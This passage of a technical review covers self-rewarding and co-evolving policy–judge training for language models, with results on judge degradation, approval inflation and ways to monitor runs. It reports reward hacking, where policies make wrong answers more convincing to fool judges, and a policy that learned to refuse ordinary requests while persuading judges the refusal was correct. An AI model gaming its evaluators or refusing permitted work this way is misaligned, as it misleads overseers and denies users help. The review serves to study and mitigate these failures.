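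*Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three ways to reward a critic whose feedback the policy uses to revise an answer. The first is based only on the quality of the feedback, the second only on whether the revised answer is better, and the third on the feedback and the revision together. Rewarding improvement makes the critic's reward depend on its effect on the policy, but another judge still has to recognise the improvement.

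### How shared weights spread improvements and errors

With one set of weights θ, every update to the answers is also an update to the judge. Let L_A be the training loss for answers and L_J a loss that measures how far the model's verdicts depart from outside labels. A small step of size η down the slope of L_A changes L_J by approximately

$$\Delta L_J \approx -\eta\,\langle \nabla L_J,\,\nabla L_A\rangle$$

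If the answer gradient and the judging gradient point in broadly the same direction, learning to answer better also makes the model a better judge. If wrong grades make the answer gradient oppose the judging gradient, the same step makes the model a worse judge, so it gives more wrong grades in the next round. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) proves both results for a single step but leaves open what happens over many rounds.

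Zhu and colleagues took four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters through three rounds of self-rewarding, mostly on safety questions. GPT-5 supplied the outside labels, which the ordinary runs did not train on. The researchers also measured *fidelity*, the share of a model's current answers on which its own verdict matched GPT-5's.

The outcome depended on the model. Llama-3.1-8B started with 85% fidelity, and its share of good answers rose from 89.9% to 92.2%. Llama-3.2-3B started with 72% fidelity, and its share fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, although nobody had tampered with its data. Changing only the training prompts caused a large decline in some models that were stable on ordinary data.

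Zhu and colleagues isolated the effect of fidelity by flipping some of the larger model's correct verdicts. The share of good answers barely changed over three rounds at 81% initial fidelity, but fell by 13.3 points at 72%. They then repeated the runs with a frozen judge. Both versions share the first update, so any later difference comes from the changing judge.

| Initial fidelity | Fall after the first update | Further fall, judge updated | Further fall, judge frozen |
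|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 0.5 points | 12.8 points | 0.1 points |
| 17% | 29.5 points | 48.8 points | 6.0 points |

At 72% fidelity, nearly all the damage came from the judge getting worse along with the policy, and almost none came from the wrong labels alone.

A frozen judge can't improve, but that did little harm here. Zhu and colleagues also tried protecting the judge partially. At the start of each round, they identified which directions in the weights would change the model's verdicts on 16 fixed answers, then halved every update's movement in those directions. The table shows the larger model's share of good answers after three rounds, which started at 89.9%.

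| Judge | Ordinary prompts | Prompts chosen to expose judging errors |
|---|---|---|
| Updated freely | 92.2% | 74.5% |
| Partly shielded | 91.9% | 85.2% |
| Frozen | 91.5% | 87.7% |

Shielding made the biggest difference to the 3-billion-parameter model, which finished at 84.4% on ordinary prompts instead of 45.4%. Shielding also blocks useful changes to the judge, because it works without outside labels and so can't distinguish them from harmful ones. Freezing was not always safer. On Qwen2.5-7B with the difficult prompts, the shielded run finished at 81.7% and the frozen run at 79.4%.

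### Checking a judge against its earlier version

An earlier remedy uses the previous round's model to spot unreliable preferences. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, rank each set of answers with both the current and the previous model. If C is the rate at which the rankings agree, the loss for a pair in which the current model prefers y to y′ is

$$C\,\ell(y \succ y') + (1-C)\,\ell(y' \succ y)$$

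where ℓ is the usual DPO loss. This loss is smallest when the model gives y a probability of exactly C of being the better answer. At C = 0.9 training pushes that probability towards 90% rather than 100%, and at C = 0.5 it pushes the model towards having no preference.

CREAM takes its scores from log-probability ratios because small models grade poorly in words. The reward in Fu and colleagues' convergence theorem is also a log-probability, although they describe it as a language-model judge, so neither result directly covers written grades. *CREAM* also has a convergence theorem, for the procedure without the consistency correction. There, the model labels each pair in the order it already prefers and then trains on that label, so it can converge even if the labels are wrong.

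The correction can't detect a bias that both versions share, because their rankings still agree. In Zhu and colleagues' test on ordinary prompts, the 3-billion-parameter model's share of good answers started at 88.6% and fell to 56.4% with CREAM, compared with 45.4% without it.

### An audit with hidden answers

GPT-5's labels can be wrong too. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, avoided this problem by using maths questions with known answers. Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters answered GSM8K questions and graded their own answers without seeing the correct ones. They then trained on pairs of one accepted and one rejected answer. Zhou also checked whether each final answer exactly matched the known one, but did not use this check in grading or training.

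On the 1,319 test questions, the 4-billion-parameter model's approval of its own answers rose from 72% to 94%, while its accuracy stayed near 20%. The result held across three random seeds. In longer, five-round runs, approval stayed near 90% and accuracy still did not clearly improve.

Zhou repeated the training with the same algorithm and data, but rewarded exact matches. The gap between approval and accuracy changed by less than one point, and accuracy rose by about three. The inflation therefore came from the judge's reward rather than the training method.

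Most of the inflation came from the policy's wrong answers becoming more convincing, not from the judge becoming more lenient. A frozen copy of the original judge approved 65% of wrong answers before training and 89% afterwards. The later answers were shorter on average and neatly set out, but their arithmetic was wrong. In Zhu and colleagues' label-flipping experiment, by contrast, most of the damage required the judge to change.

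Judges that had played no part in training also approved the new errors. The table gives the share of the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers that each judge approved. All judges were frozen for the comparison.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65% | 91% |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma must all approve | 44% | 55% |

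Zhou attributes this to a weakness the judges share. Without a reference answer, each judge responds to how plausible an answer looks, so a policy that makes wrong answers more plausible raises every judge's approval. Requiring unanimous approval doesn't filter out answers that look right to all of them. When Zhou used unanimous approval by the three families as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%. The share approved by a larger Qwen judge that supplied no reward rose from 56% to 85%.

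With Gemma-3-12B as both policy and judge, approval inflated by 16 to 21 points in three of five seeds and did not rise in the other two. Accuracy stayed near 24% in all five.

### Why the gap shrinks at high accuracy

Let A be the policy's accuracy, F the share of wrong answers that the judge approves, and M the share of correct answers that it rejects. The gap between approval and accuracy is

$$(1-A)F - AM \;\le\; 1-A$$

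The bound holds for any judge, since approval can't exceed 100%. To forecast the gap before training, Zhou substitutes the policy's starting accuracy, which works only if training doesn't lower accuracy. The 4-billion-parameter model started at 20.9% accuracy, which gives a ceiling of 79.1 points. The observed gap was 73.5.

Zhou deliberately kept that accuracy low by turning off the policy's thinking mode and requiring a short structured answer, which suppressed its reasoning and left many errors for training to exploit. With reasoning allowed, a similar test on a related set of maths problems started at 84% accuracy and ended with a gap of only 8.6 points. On TruthfulQA, where the policy started at 89%, approval stayed slightly below accuracy.

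The gap can be small even when the judge is unreliable. In the run with reasoning, the judge still approved 54% of the wrong answers after training, but the gap was small because the policy gave few wrong answers. If a developer used the same judge on harder questions, the gap could widen without any further training.

### Making the judge answer first

Zhou then looked for a way to make the judge reject these errors. When told to solve the problem itself and reject uncertain answers, the judge still approved 71.9% of the wrong ones. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, false approvals fell to 1.2%. Both tests used the same 128 questions and showed the judge the policy's answer.

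A judge that solves a problem independently can approve a wrong answer only by making the same mistake. It should therefore approve wrong answers no more often than it gets those problems wrong itself, which is about 7% of the time here. The judge that was told to recompute approved 71.9% of wrong answers, about ten times that limit, so it can't have been working independently. Zhou attributes this to the visible answer anchoring the judge's verdict.

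Zhou also used an independent verdict as the training reward, hiding the policy's answer until the judge had produced its own answer. Across three seeds, the judge approved none of about 380 wrong answers. The change prevented inflated rewards, but the policy's accuracy on maths stayed roughly flat.

The fix depends on a judge that can solve the problem. Qwen3-4B solved 93% of these questions as a judge working out its own answer, but about 20% as a policy with its reasoning suppressed. If the policy already reasoned as well as its judge, the judge would have no such advantage, and the two might make more of the same mistakes. The judge's answer would then work much like a majority-vote label based on a single vote.

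Zhou ran a test on programming problems without any training. A 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem, and Zhou picked one that the judge approved, if there was one. Having the judge solve the problem first reduced the gap between approval and true success from 38 to 23 points for an 8-billion-parameter judge. But it raised the gap from 59 to 64 points for a weaker 1.7-billion-parameter judge, whose own solutions were mostly wrong.

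Zhou's procedure also needs a final answer to compare or a program to test. Requests for essays or advice have many good answers that don't match, and developers most need written grades for these tasks. Zhou suggests the judge could commit to grading criteria first, but did not test this.

### Whether stronger judges slow the divergence

The two main studies of judge strength used frozen judges, so they can show how quickly a policy exploits a judge of a given strength, but not how a judge changes when it trains with the policy.

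In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained Qwen2.5 policies of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, in 12 pairings with frozen judges. Wang measured each judge's skill by its *AUC*, the chance that it scores a correct answer above a wrong one. The degree of fooling is how far the false approval rate has moved from its starting value towards 100%. The table covers five judges of the smaller policy, which started at 33% accuracy.

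| Frozen judge | AUC at the start | Steps until 30% fooled | Fooled, steps 101–150 | Policy accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B | 0.74 | 14 | 98% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3B | 0.84 | 17 | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7B | 0.89 | 49 | 37% | 33% |
| Llama-3.1, 8B | 0.84 | 23 | 67% | 30% |
| OLMo-2, 7B | 0.83 | 17 | 85% | 21% |

Within each family, the policy fooled the larger judge less. Size did not reliably predict this across families, since three judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters ended between 37% and 85%.

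Wang also asked whether the judge's own skill or its lead over the policy determines how easily the policy fools it. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy with the 3-billion-parameter judge has a larger gap in both size and skill than the 1.5-billion-parameter policy with the 7-billion-parameter judge. If the lead were what mattered, the first pair should have taken at least as long to reach the 30% mark, but it took 17 steps while the second took 45. Across all 12 pairings, the final degree of fooling correlated at −0.69 with the judge's AUC and −0.30 with its lead. Twelve pairings are too few to separate the two explanations formally, and only one included a judge smaller than its policy.

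A stronger judge slowed the exploitation but did not make either policy clearly better at maths. No pairing of policy and judge gained more than four points in average accuracy at any evaluation. When Wang rewarded correct answers instead, the larger policy gained 5.4 points, so the judge's reward explains its lack of progress. The smaller policy showed no clear gain even then, so its lack of progress can't be due to the judge's reward alone.

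The forecast based on starting accuracy failed in another pairing. With a 1-billion-parameter OLMo judge, the smaller policy's accuracy fell from 33% to 2% while the judge's approval reached 100%. The gap was 98 points, well above the 67 that the policy's starting accuracy would allow. These results also limit the case for freezing a judge. Freezing stops the judge from deteriorating, as it did in Zhu and colleagues' three-round runs, but leaves flaws that the policy could exploit in a longer or more aggressive run.

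*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* tracked policies for up to 1,200 training steps on open-ended requests. Its judges learned from labels by gpt-oss-120b, a larger open-weight model from OpenAI, and were then frozen. Increasing the size of judges that scored without reasoning from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters raised peak quality but only delayed the severe reward hacking mentioned earlier.

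Only some reasoning judges did better, and a test of judging accuracy would not have predicted which. A 4-billion-parameter judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning, while an 8-billion-parameter judge had learned to reason without those examples. They agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally, scoring 85.9 and 86.0 on a scale where 100 is perfect. Policies trained against the smaller judge earned high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but those trained against the larger one showed the usual reward hacking.

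The high scores came from another form of exploitation. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained against the 4-billion-parameter judge had learned to refuse ordinary requests and add text that persuaded judges the refusal was correct. Its scores from gpt-oss-120b rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, so the change might not have appeared in a shorter run. The strategy also worked on GPT-4.1, which had no role in training. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the policy scored 89.6% on the creative writing part of Arena-Hard, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. The researchers found the strategy by reading the policy's answers, and it appeared in all of the more than 100 they inspected.

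## Telling convergence, cycling and drift apart during a run

The training reward rises in successful runs, but it also rose in many of the failed runs described so far. When the judge changes during training, the scale of the reward changes too, so a rise may reflect only a more generous judge. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (Simione and Nolfi, 2019) describes the same problem in predator and prey robots that evolve against each other. If the predators' score stays level, either neither side is improving or both are improving equally fast. If it rises, either the predators have got better or the prey have got worse.

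A reward on a fixed scale can mislead too. Batjargal and Tomuro (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation*, adapted SPARK, in which one model learns both to answer and to evaluate answers, to programming. The reward was based on the share of unit tests that a program passed. Over six iterations, the pass rate on the training problems rose from 59.3% to 69.6%, while accuracy on HumanEval, a separate set of 164 problems, fell from 79.9% to 77.4%. A comparison run that trained only on the test results also improved on its training problems, but finished at its starting HumanEval score of 79.6%. The two training curves would not have told anyone which run was losing ground elsewhere. (The fall on HumanEval amounts to about four problems, and each method had only one run.)

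### Scoring every policy with every judge

Four measurements, taken in order, can separate the possible outcomes:

1. Save the policy and the judge together at intervals, along with the policy's answers to a fixed set of prompts.
2. Score every saved policy's answers with every saved judge.
3. Compare the saved policies head to head under one fixed judge.
4. Check the answers against outside labels that neither learner trains on.

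*Skill Rating for Generative Models* (Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues, 2018) took the second measurement for a GAN by testing 20 saved generators against 20 saved discriminators from the same run. A generator's average success at fooling all the discriminators tracked its progress about as well as a separate image classifier did. On hand-drawn apples, a classifier trained on photographs of house numbers gave the untrained generator the best score, while ratings from the run's own discriminators tracked the visible improvement in the images.

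Each test also included real images, so a discriminator couldn't do well by calling everything fake. A language-model judge needs a similar control, such as a few answers known to be good or bad. Olsson and colleagues warn that their scores are only relative, and that a generator with little variety can score well because the discriminators look at one sample at a time. A policy that has collapsed onto one style could go unnoticed for the same reason, so it helps to count distinct answers too.

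Raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable, so a better table entry is the share of prompts on which a saved judge prefers a saved policy's answer to the starting model's. With 20 checkpoints and 200 prompts, filling the table takes about 4,000 answers and 80,000 comparisons. If one model plays both roles, each saved copy serves as both policy and judge. In majority-vote training, the judge at each checkpoint is the list of answers that won the vote at that checkpoint.

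The table can show how much of a rise in reward comes from each learner. Suppose the first judge prefers the first policy's answers on 60% of prompts, and the second judge prefers the second policy's on 80%. If the first judge prefers the second policy's answers on only 62%, the change in the policy accounts for 2 points of the rise and the change in the judge for 18. *EvoRS* makes a similar comparison before changing its judge. It scores the same saved answers with the current judge and several candidates, and keeps the current judge if no candidate is better. Removing the option to keep the current judge lowered the final policy's role-play score from 65.7 to 63.9.

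### The pattern each outcome produces

In the earlier model of answer length and a length bonus, excess length x and bonus y circle around zero when there is no damping. A judge saved at one time gives a policy saved at another time a length reward of y × x. The table covers four checkpoints from one cycle.

| Policy saved at | Judge at 1/8 lap | Judge at 3/8 lap | Judge at 5/8 lap | Judge at 7/8 lap |
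|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/8 lap | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3/8 lap | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| 5/8 lap | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| 7/8 lap | −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

The next lap repeats the same rows and columns. The training reward follows the diagonal, which goes 0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5, so it rises and falls twice per lap. A cycle length estimated from the reward curve would therefore be half the true value.

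In the runaway version, x and y grow together. Every judge in the run, including the first, then scores later policies higher than earlier ones. Steady improvement would produce the same pattern, so distinguishing the two requires outside labels.

| Outcome | Scores from the run's own judges | Head-to-head results | Outside labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement | Later policies score higher | Later policies win | Rise |
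| Convergence | Late rows and columns stop changing | Late policies tie | Level, whether high or low |
| Cycling | Rows and columns repeat | Policies one lap apart tie, and rings may appear | Usually rise and fall repeatedly |
| Drift | Later policies score higher, at least under later judges | Later policies often win | Stall or fall |

### Splitting win rates into a ranking and a cycle

Head-to-head results can mix steady progress with rotation. Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, separate the two. If p_ij is the rate at which checkpoint i beats checkpoint j, and there are n checkpoints, the split is

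$$A_{ij} = \log\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}, \qquad r_i = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j} A_{ij}, \qquad A_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + C_{ij}$$

A_ij is the log-odds that checkpoint i beats checkpoint j, which is zero when the win rate is 50%. The rating r_i is checkpoint i's average log-odds against all checkpoints, counting its log-odds against itself as zero. The differences r_i − r_j form the ranking part of A, and the remainder, C, is the cyclic part. A Bradley-Terry model, or the equivalent Elo ratings, fits the win rates exactly only if C is zero. *Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* (2024) notes that this split is unique. The two parts are orthogonal, so their sums of squares add up to that of A. Each part's share of the total measures its importance.

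| Case | Win rates: 1 v 2, 2 v 3, 1 v 3 | Log-odds | Ratings | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | 0.70, 0.70, 0.30 | 0.85, 0.85, −0.85 | 0, 0, 0 | 0.85, 0.85, −0.85 |
| Ranking | 0.70, 0.70, 0.845 | 0.85, 0.85, 1.70 | 0.85, 0, −0.85 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ranking with equal margins | 0.70, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.85 | 0.56, 0, −0.56 | 0.28, 0.28, −0.28 |

In the ring, each checkpoint beats the next 70% of the time, and the third beats the first at the same rate. Checkpoint 1's log-odds against itself, checkpoint 2 and checkpoint 3 are 0, 0.85 and −0.85, which average zero. The other two checkpoints also average zero, so all three ratings are equal and the results are entirely cyclic. In the second case, checkpoint 1's log-odds are 0, 0.85 and 1.70, which average 0.85. The rating differences match all three results exactly, so the results have no cyclic part.

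The third case has a clear order from best to worst, yet a ninth of its sum of squares is cyclic. Each neighbouring pair has log-odds of 0.85, so ratings could fit exactly only if the outer pair had log-odds of 1.70, and its log-odds are lower than that. *On the Limitations of Elo* (2022) argues that real games often have a consistent order that no ratings fit exactly. *Ordinal Potential-based Player Rating* (2023) shows that a related decomposition can represent a consistently ordered game using only cyclic components. A cyclic part is therefore only a reason to look for a ring of checkpoints, in which each beats the next more than half the time and the last beats the first.

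Sampling noise also looks cyclic. Twenty checkpoints form 190 pairs, but ratings can account for only 19 independent differences. The other 171 count as cyclic, so if the checkpoints were identical and their results differed only by chance, about 90% of the variation would be cyclic. With 200 comparisons per pair, chance alone typically moves a log-odds value by about 0.14, so a cyclic part of that size is little evidence of real cycling. Adding half a win to each side keeps the log-odds finite when a win rate is 0 or 1.

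Balduzzi and colleagues found a cycle among three Go programs. One version of AlphaGo beat a second version 70% of the time, the second version always beat a program called Zen, and Zen beat the first version 60% of the time. Elo ratings predicted the wrong favourite in two of the three pairings.

They also extend the split to tables of agents and tasks, and the same method works for tables of policies and judges. Subtracting the overall mean, then each row's and column's average deviation from it, leaves only the interaction between particular policies and judges. In the length cycle, every row and column averages zero, so the whole table is interaction.

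*Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) describes a test that takes less compute on long runs, the *dominance tournament*. A checkpoint joins the dominant list only if it beats every checkpoint already on it. In the three-way ring, the list stops growing after two entries. Counting wins can hide such a reversal, because a checkpoint that beats 499 of 500 opponents ranks above one that beats 498, even if it loses when the two play each other.

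### Keeping outside labels out of the loop

The run's own judges can't establish general progress. Simione and Nolfi describe earlier robots that evolved against an archive of past opponents and kept improving against it, but ended up less effective than robots evolved without it. In *Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026), a language model evolved programs that fight for control of a simulated computer. A program that had trained against a single opponent beat only about 28% of 294 human-written programs. When each new program had to beat all earlier champions, later programs also became stronger against the human-written ones. The human-written programs took no part in that training, so better results against them were evidence of general progress.

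Outside labels should come from prompts that neither learner trains on, and developers shouldn't use them to choose checkpoints or settings, because the labels would then influence training. Zhou used hidden maths answers as outside labels, and *EvoRS* hid its audit categories from the agent that redesigned the judge.

The most useful number is the gap between the average reward and true accuracy on the policy's current answers. In a healthy run in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), the gap stayed between −0.04 and −0.06 for all 100 steps, so the judge was slightly strict. A constant gap like this does little harm, but a growing gap suggests drift. With 400 labels per checkpoint, the margin of error on accuracy is about five percentage points.

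### Cheaper signals and their false alarms

Between full measurements, developers can watch signals that need almost no extra resources, though none is conclusive. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking score distributions, disagreement among verifiers, and answers with unusually high rewards but weak independent support.

**Spread of rewards within a group.** GRPO learns only from reward differences within a group, so a shrinking spread weakens training. *EvoRS* suggests that the criteria may be too general to separate the answers, or that the scorer may give different answers similar scores. The spread may also shrink because the policy has mastered the prompts. A wide spread doesn't rule out reward hacking. In the role-play experiment, a rival method had about twice *EvoRS*'s spread but a higher rate of reward hacking, 9.6% against 5.3%.

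**Entropy.** He and colleagues found that entropy fell faster in majority-vote training than in training on true labels. But the base models that collapsed early started with higher entropy, so high entropy doesn't mean a run is safe.

**Answer length and distance from the original model.** In Batjargal and Tomuro's run, the average training answer shrank from 185 tokens to 86, and by the fifth iteration the KL divergence from the original model was about 34 times that of the comparison run. Their run also made more updates, which may explain part of this. With two confidence rewards, Yang and colleagues instead saw answers grow far too long as the spread of rewards shrank. Length can also change because some tasks call for longer or shorter answers.

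**Agreement between judges.** Agreement between separate judges can rise because the answers are correct or because the judges share a weakness.

Even a measure based on true labels can give a false alarm. When He and colleagues trained models to verify their own answers to arithmetic puzzles, the accuracy of the rewards dropped around step 200, then recovered and settled above 50%. True performance rose throughout, so stopping at the dip would have ended a successful run.

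### Collapse as a test of the starting model

A short run that collapses can help developers choose a model for later training. He et al. define the *collapse step* as the first step of majority-vote training at which fewer than 1% of the rewards match the true ones. They measured it for seven models from three families, using settings chosen to speed up collapse. The models collapsed at steps 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195.

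Models that took longer to collapse gained more on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition from ordinary training on true labels. The collapse step predicted these gains better than the difference between pass@256 and pass@1. The seven short runs used an estimated 1.19 billion tokens, compared with 6.66 billion for training all seven models on true labels.

Three models collapsed by step 22 and the other four lasted past step 100, so the difference between these two groups may account for much of the correlation. He and colleagues state that the test needs no true labels, but their formula compares every reward with the true one. A developer without labels could watch for the policy giving the same answer to unrelated questions. The 1% threshold also comes too late to serve as a warning in a run that matters, because by then nearly all the policy's answers are wrong and agree with one another.

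### How often to take outside labels

To reveal a cycle of L steps, outside labels must be less than L/2 steps apart. The limit is L/4 if quality peaks twice per cycle, as in the length example, where answers pass through the right length once while growing and once while shrinking. Labeling every L/8 steps leaves some margin.

| Length of the cycle | Longest interval, one peak per lap | Longest interval, two peaks per lap | Practical interval |
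|---|---|---|---|
| 54 steps | Under 27 steps | Under 13.5 steps | About 7 steps |
| 200 steps | Under 100 steps | Under 50 steps | 25 steps |
| 1,000 steps | Under 500 steps | Under 250 steps | 125 steps |

The three-style policy completes a cycle in about 54 steps at η = 1. If its quality peaked once per cycle and developers labelled its answers every 50 steps, the results would appear to cycle every 675 steps. Over 300 steps, they could show a steady decline, and the developers would mistake cycling for drift. Labelling at irregular intervals makes this error less likely.

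Labelling every seven steps would be expensive, but developers can label after the run if they saved the checkpoints. They can first score the saved answers with the saved judges, estimate the length of a lap from how often the rows repeat, and then choose which checkpoints to label. They need at least two laps, because a single rise and fall also occurs when majority-vote training collapses. With eight sets of 400 labels spaced evenly over a lap, they could estimate how far quality swings either side of its average to within about 2.5 percentage points.

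### From symptom to first remedy

The remedies below come from the experiments and models in earlier sections. Some symptoms can occur together, and one remedy may not fix them all. For example, freezing a judge leaves its existing flaws in place.

| Symptom | Likely coupling | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Reward rises, outside labels fall, and the first judge also approves the new answers | The policy is exploiting a flaw that the judge had from the start | Label the newest answers and retrain on all labels so far, or make the judge solve the problem first |
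| Later judges approve old wrong answers that the first judge rejected | Training on answers is changing a judge that shares the policy's weights | Freeze the judge or limit changes to it |
| Rows and columns of the policy-by-judge table repeat | The judge penalises each change in the policy, with too little damping | Use smaller steps, regularise the judge, and retrain it on pooled data |
| Saved policies form a ring under a frozen judge | The judge's preferences are circular | Strengthen the KL penalty, or use optimistic updates |
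| The policy gives the same answer to unrelated questions | The policy's own votes set the reward, and its shared weights spread the error | Return to an earlier checkpoint and take votes from a slower or different model |
| All tables are stable, but outside labels are poor | The pair has settled at a bad equilibrium | Restart the policy from its base with new labels and a larger reward model |
| Rewards within a group are nearly equal, and outside labels are good | The policy has mastered the prompts | Use harder prompts |
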